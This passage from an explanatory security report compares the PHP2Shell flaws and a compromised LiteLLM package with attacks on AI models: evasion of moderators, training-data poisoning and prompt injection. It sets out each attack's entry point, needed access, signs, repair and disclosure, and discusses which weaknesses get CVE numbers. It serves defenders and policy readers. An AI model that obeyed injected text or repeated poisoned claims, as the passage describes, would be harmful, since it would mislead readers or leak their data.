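The malicious version was available from Python's main package library for 1 hour and 44 minutes. It ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Besides passwords and cloud accounts, it searched for the login files of AI coding tools and the model settings in LiteLLM's database. An attacker with that access to the news-answer service could spend the operator's money, read readers' questions, or point the service at another model.

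Cory Michal, a security executive quoted by ITPro, said that the March attack was one of the more serious incidents involving AI tools because it was "not just an abuse of model behavior". The comparison is fair, but the clean-up also shows that victims of conventional attacks can more easily find out whether they were affected and respond. Investigators could publish the affected version number and the exact hours, so anyone could check whether they had installed it and change their passwords. Nobody could publish a similar list for a false claim that had entered several companies' training data through a thousand web pages.

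### The attacks side by side

The table sets PHP2Shell and the LiteLLM compromise beside three kinds of attack on models.

| | PHP2Shell | Compromised package | Evasion | Poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A web request | A software update | A post, image or video | Text or data used for training | A message, page or file that the model reads |
| Access needed | A connection to the server; no login | Control of the developer's release process | An account that can post | The ability to publish where a crawler collects, or to supply a dataset | The ability to put text in front of the model |
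| Signs of compromise | Crashes, strange files, new logins; sometimes none | A known bad version on the computer | None in the system; readers may complain | Usually none until the trigger or subject comes up | An odd action in the logs, or a slanted answer |
| Repair | Update PHP, then replace stolen passwords | Remove the version, then replace stolen passwords | Delete the item and adjust or retrain the filter | Retrain without the poison, or return to a clean version | Limit what the model can do; training reduces the risk |
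| Recurrence | Not through the same fault; related faults appear | Possible if the attacker regains control | Likely with a new disguise | Possible if the next crawl collects the same pages | Likely with new wording |
| Disclosure | Private report, embargo, then a public notice | Immediate public warning | No settled procedure | No settled procedure | Case by case; some flaws in products get public notices |

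Disclosure differs so much between AI models and conventional software because an embargo depends on having a patch to wait for. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises developers to reply quickly to a private report and to agree on a publication date with the person who sent it. A researcher who finds a new way to disguise abuse from automated moderators has no patch to schedule publication around. Publishing the method helps operators test for it but also helps spammers use it, while keeping it secret leaves operators unaware that they need to test.

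Developers of conventional software haven't settled how to release security fixes either. LiteLLM now plans to give fixes for the most serious flaws privately to some organisations before publishing them. Those organisations would be safer, but everyone else would run the flawed version for longer, and the PHP embargo shows how easily such secrets leak.

### Which weaknesses get a CVE number

The main public record of software vulnerabilities is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the non-profit MITRE runs with backing from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CVE gives each vulnerability a number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. The two PHP2Shell flaws are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619.

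Most weaknesses in models don't get a CVE number. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many models run on, argues that a number should usually go to the software that loads or uses a model, not to the model itself. Under CVE's policy, a weakness in a product counts as a vulnerability only if it breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that sometimes misjudges a sentence comes with no such guarantee. According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's AI Working Group likewise wrote in a draft guide that most problems arise in the applications.

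The group has also tried to decide which prompt injections should receive CVE numbers. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the group's early view was that an injection generally shouldn't receive a number if it merely gets past a detector, but can if it produces a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot is of the second kind and has a number.

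This boundary excludes much of what matters to a service that provides information. If the contractor's hidden line had made the news-answer service leak readers' messages, the flaw could have qualified. Making the service leave out the bridge's cost probably wouldn't have qualified, even though readers couldn't have noticed the omission. Planted telephone numbers and inflated review scores probably wouldn't qualify either.

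The restriction has a practical reason, which is that a CVE record is most useful when it names a product, the affected versions and a fix. A finding such as "This moderator passes 73% of rewritten posts" includes no fix, and the figure changes with the attacker's effort. If every known way of fooling a filter had its own CVE number, the list would grow without limit and few entries would ever be closed. A separate public record of measured weaknesses, with the model, test and date for each, would suit these attacks better.

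Ordinary software flaws are also straining the catalogue. In *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine quoted a forecast of 70,135 new entries for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. According to notes from a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, much of the extra work comes from AI tools that find flaws in conventional code. Participants complained of duplicates and false reports. PHP's developers handled more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports that summer and autumn, according to @IT. Speakers at the forum also stressed that a CVE number identifies a vulnerability but doesn't show how urgent it is.

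Many companies check their installed software against the CVE list. For the news-answer service, such a check would find an outdated copy of PHP, but it wouldn't show how many disguised comments get past the filter or how often the service repeats a planted claim. The operator would have to test for those separately and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.
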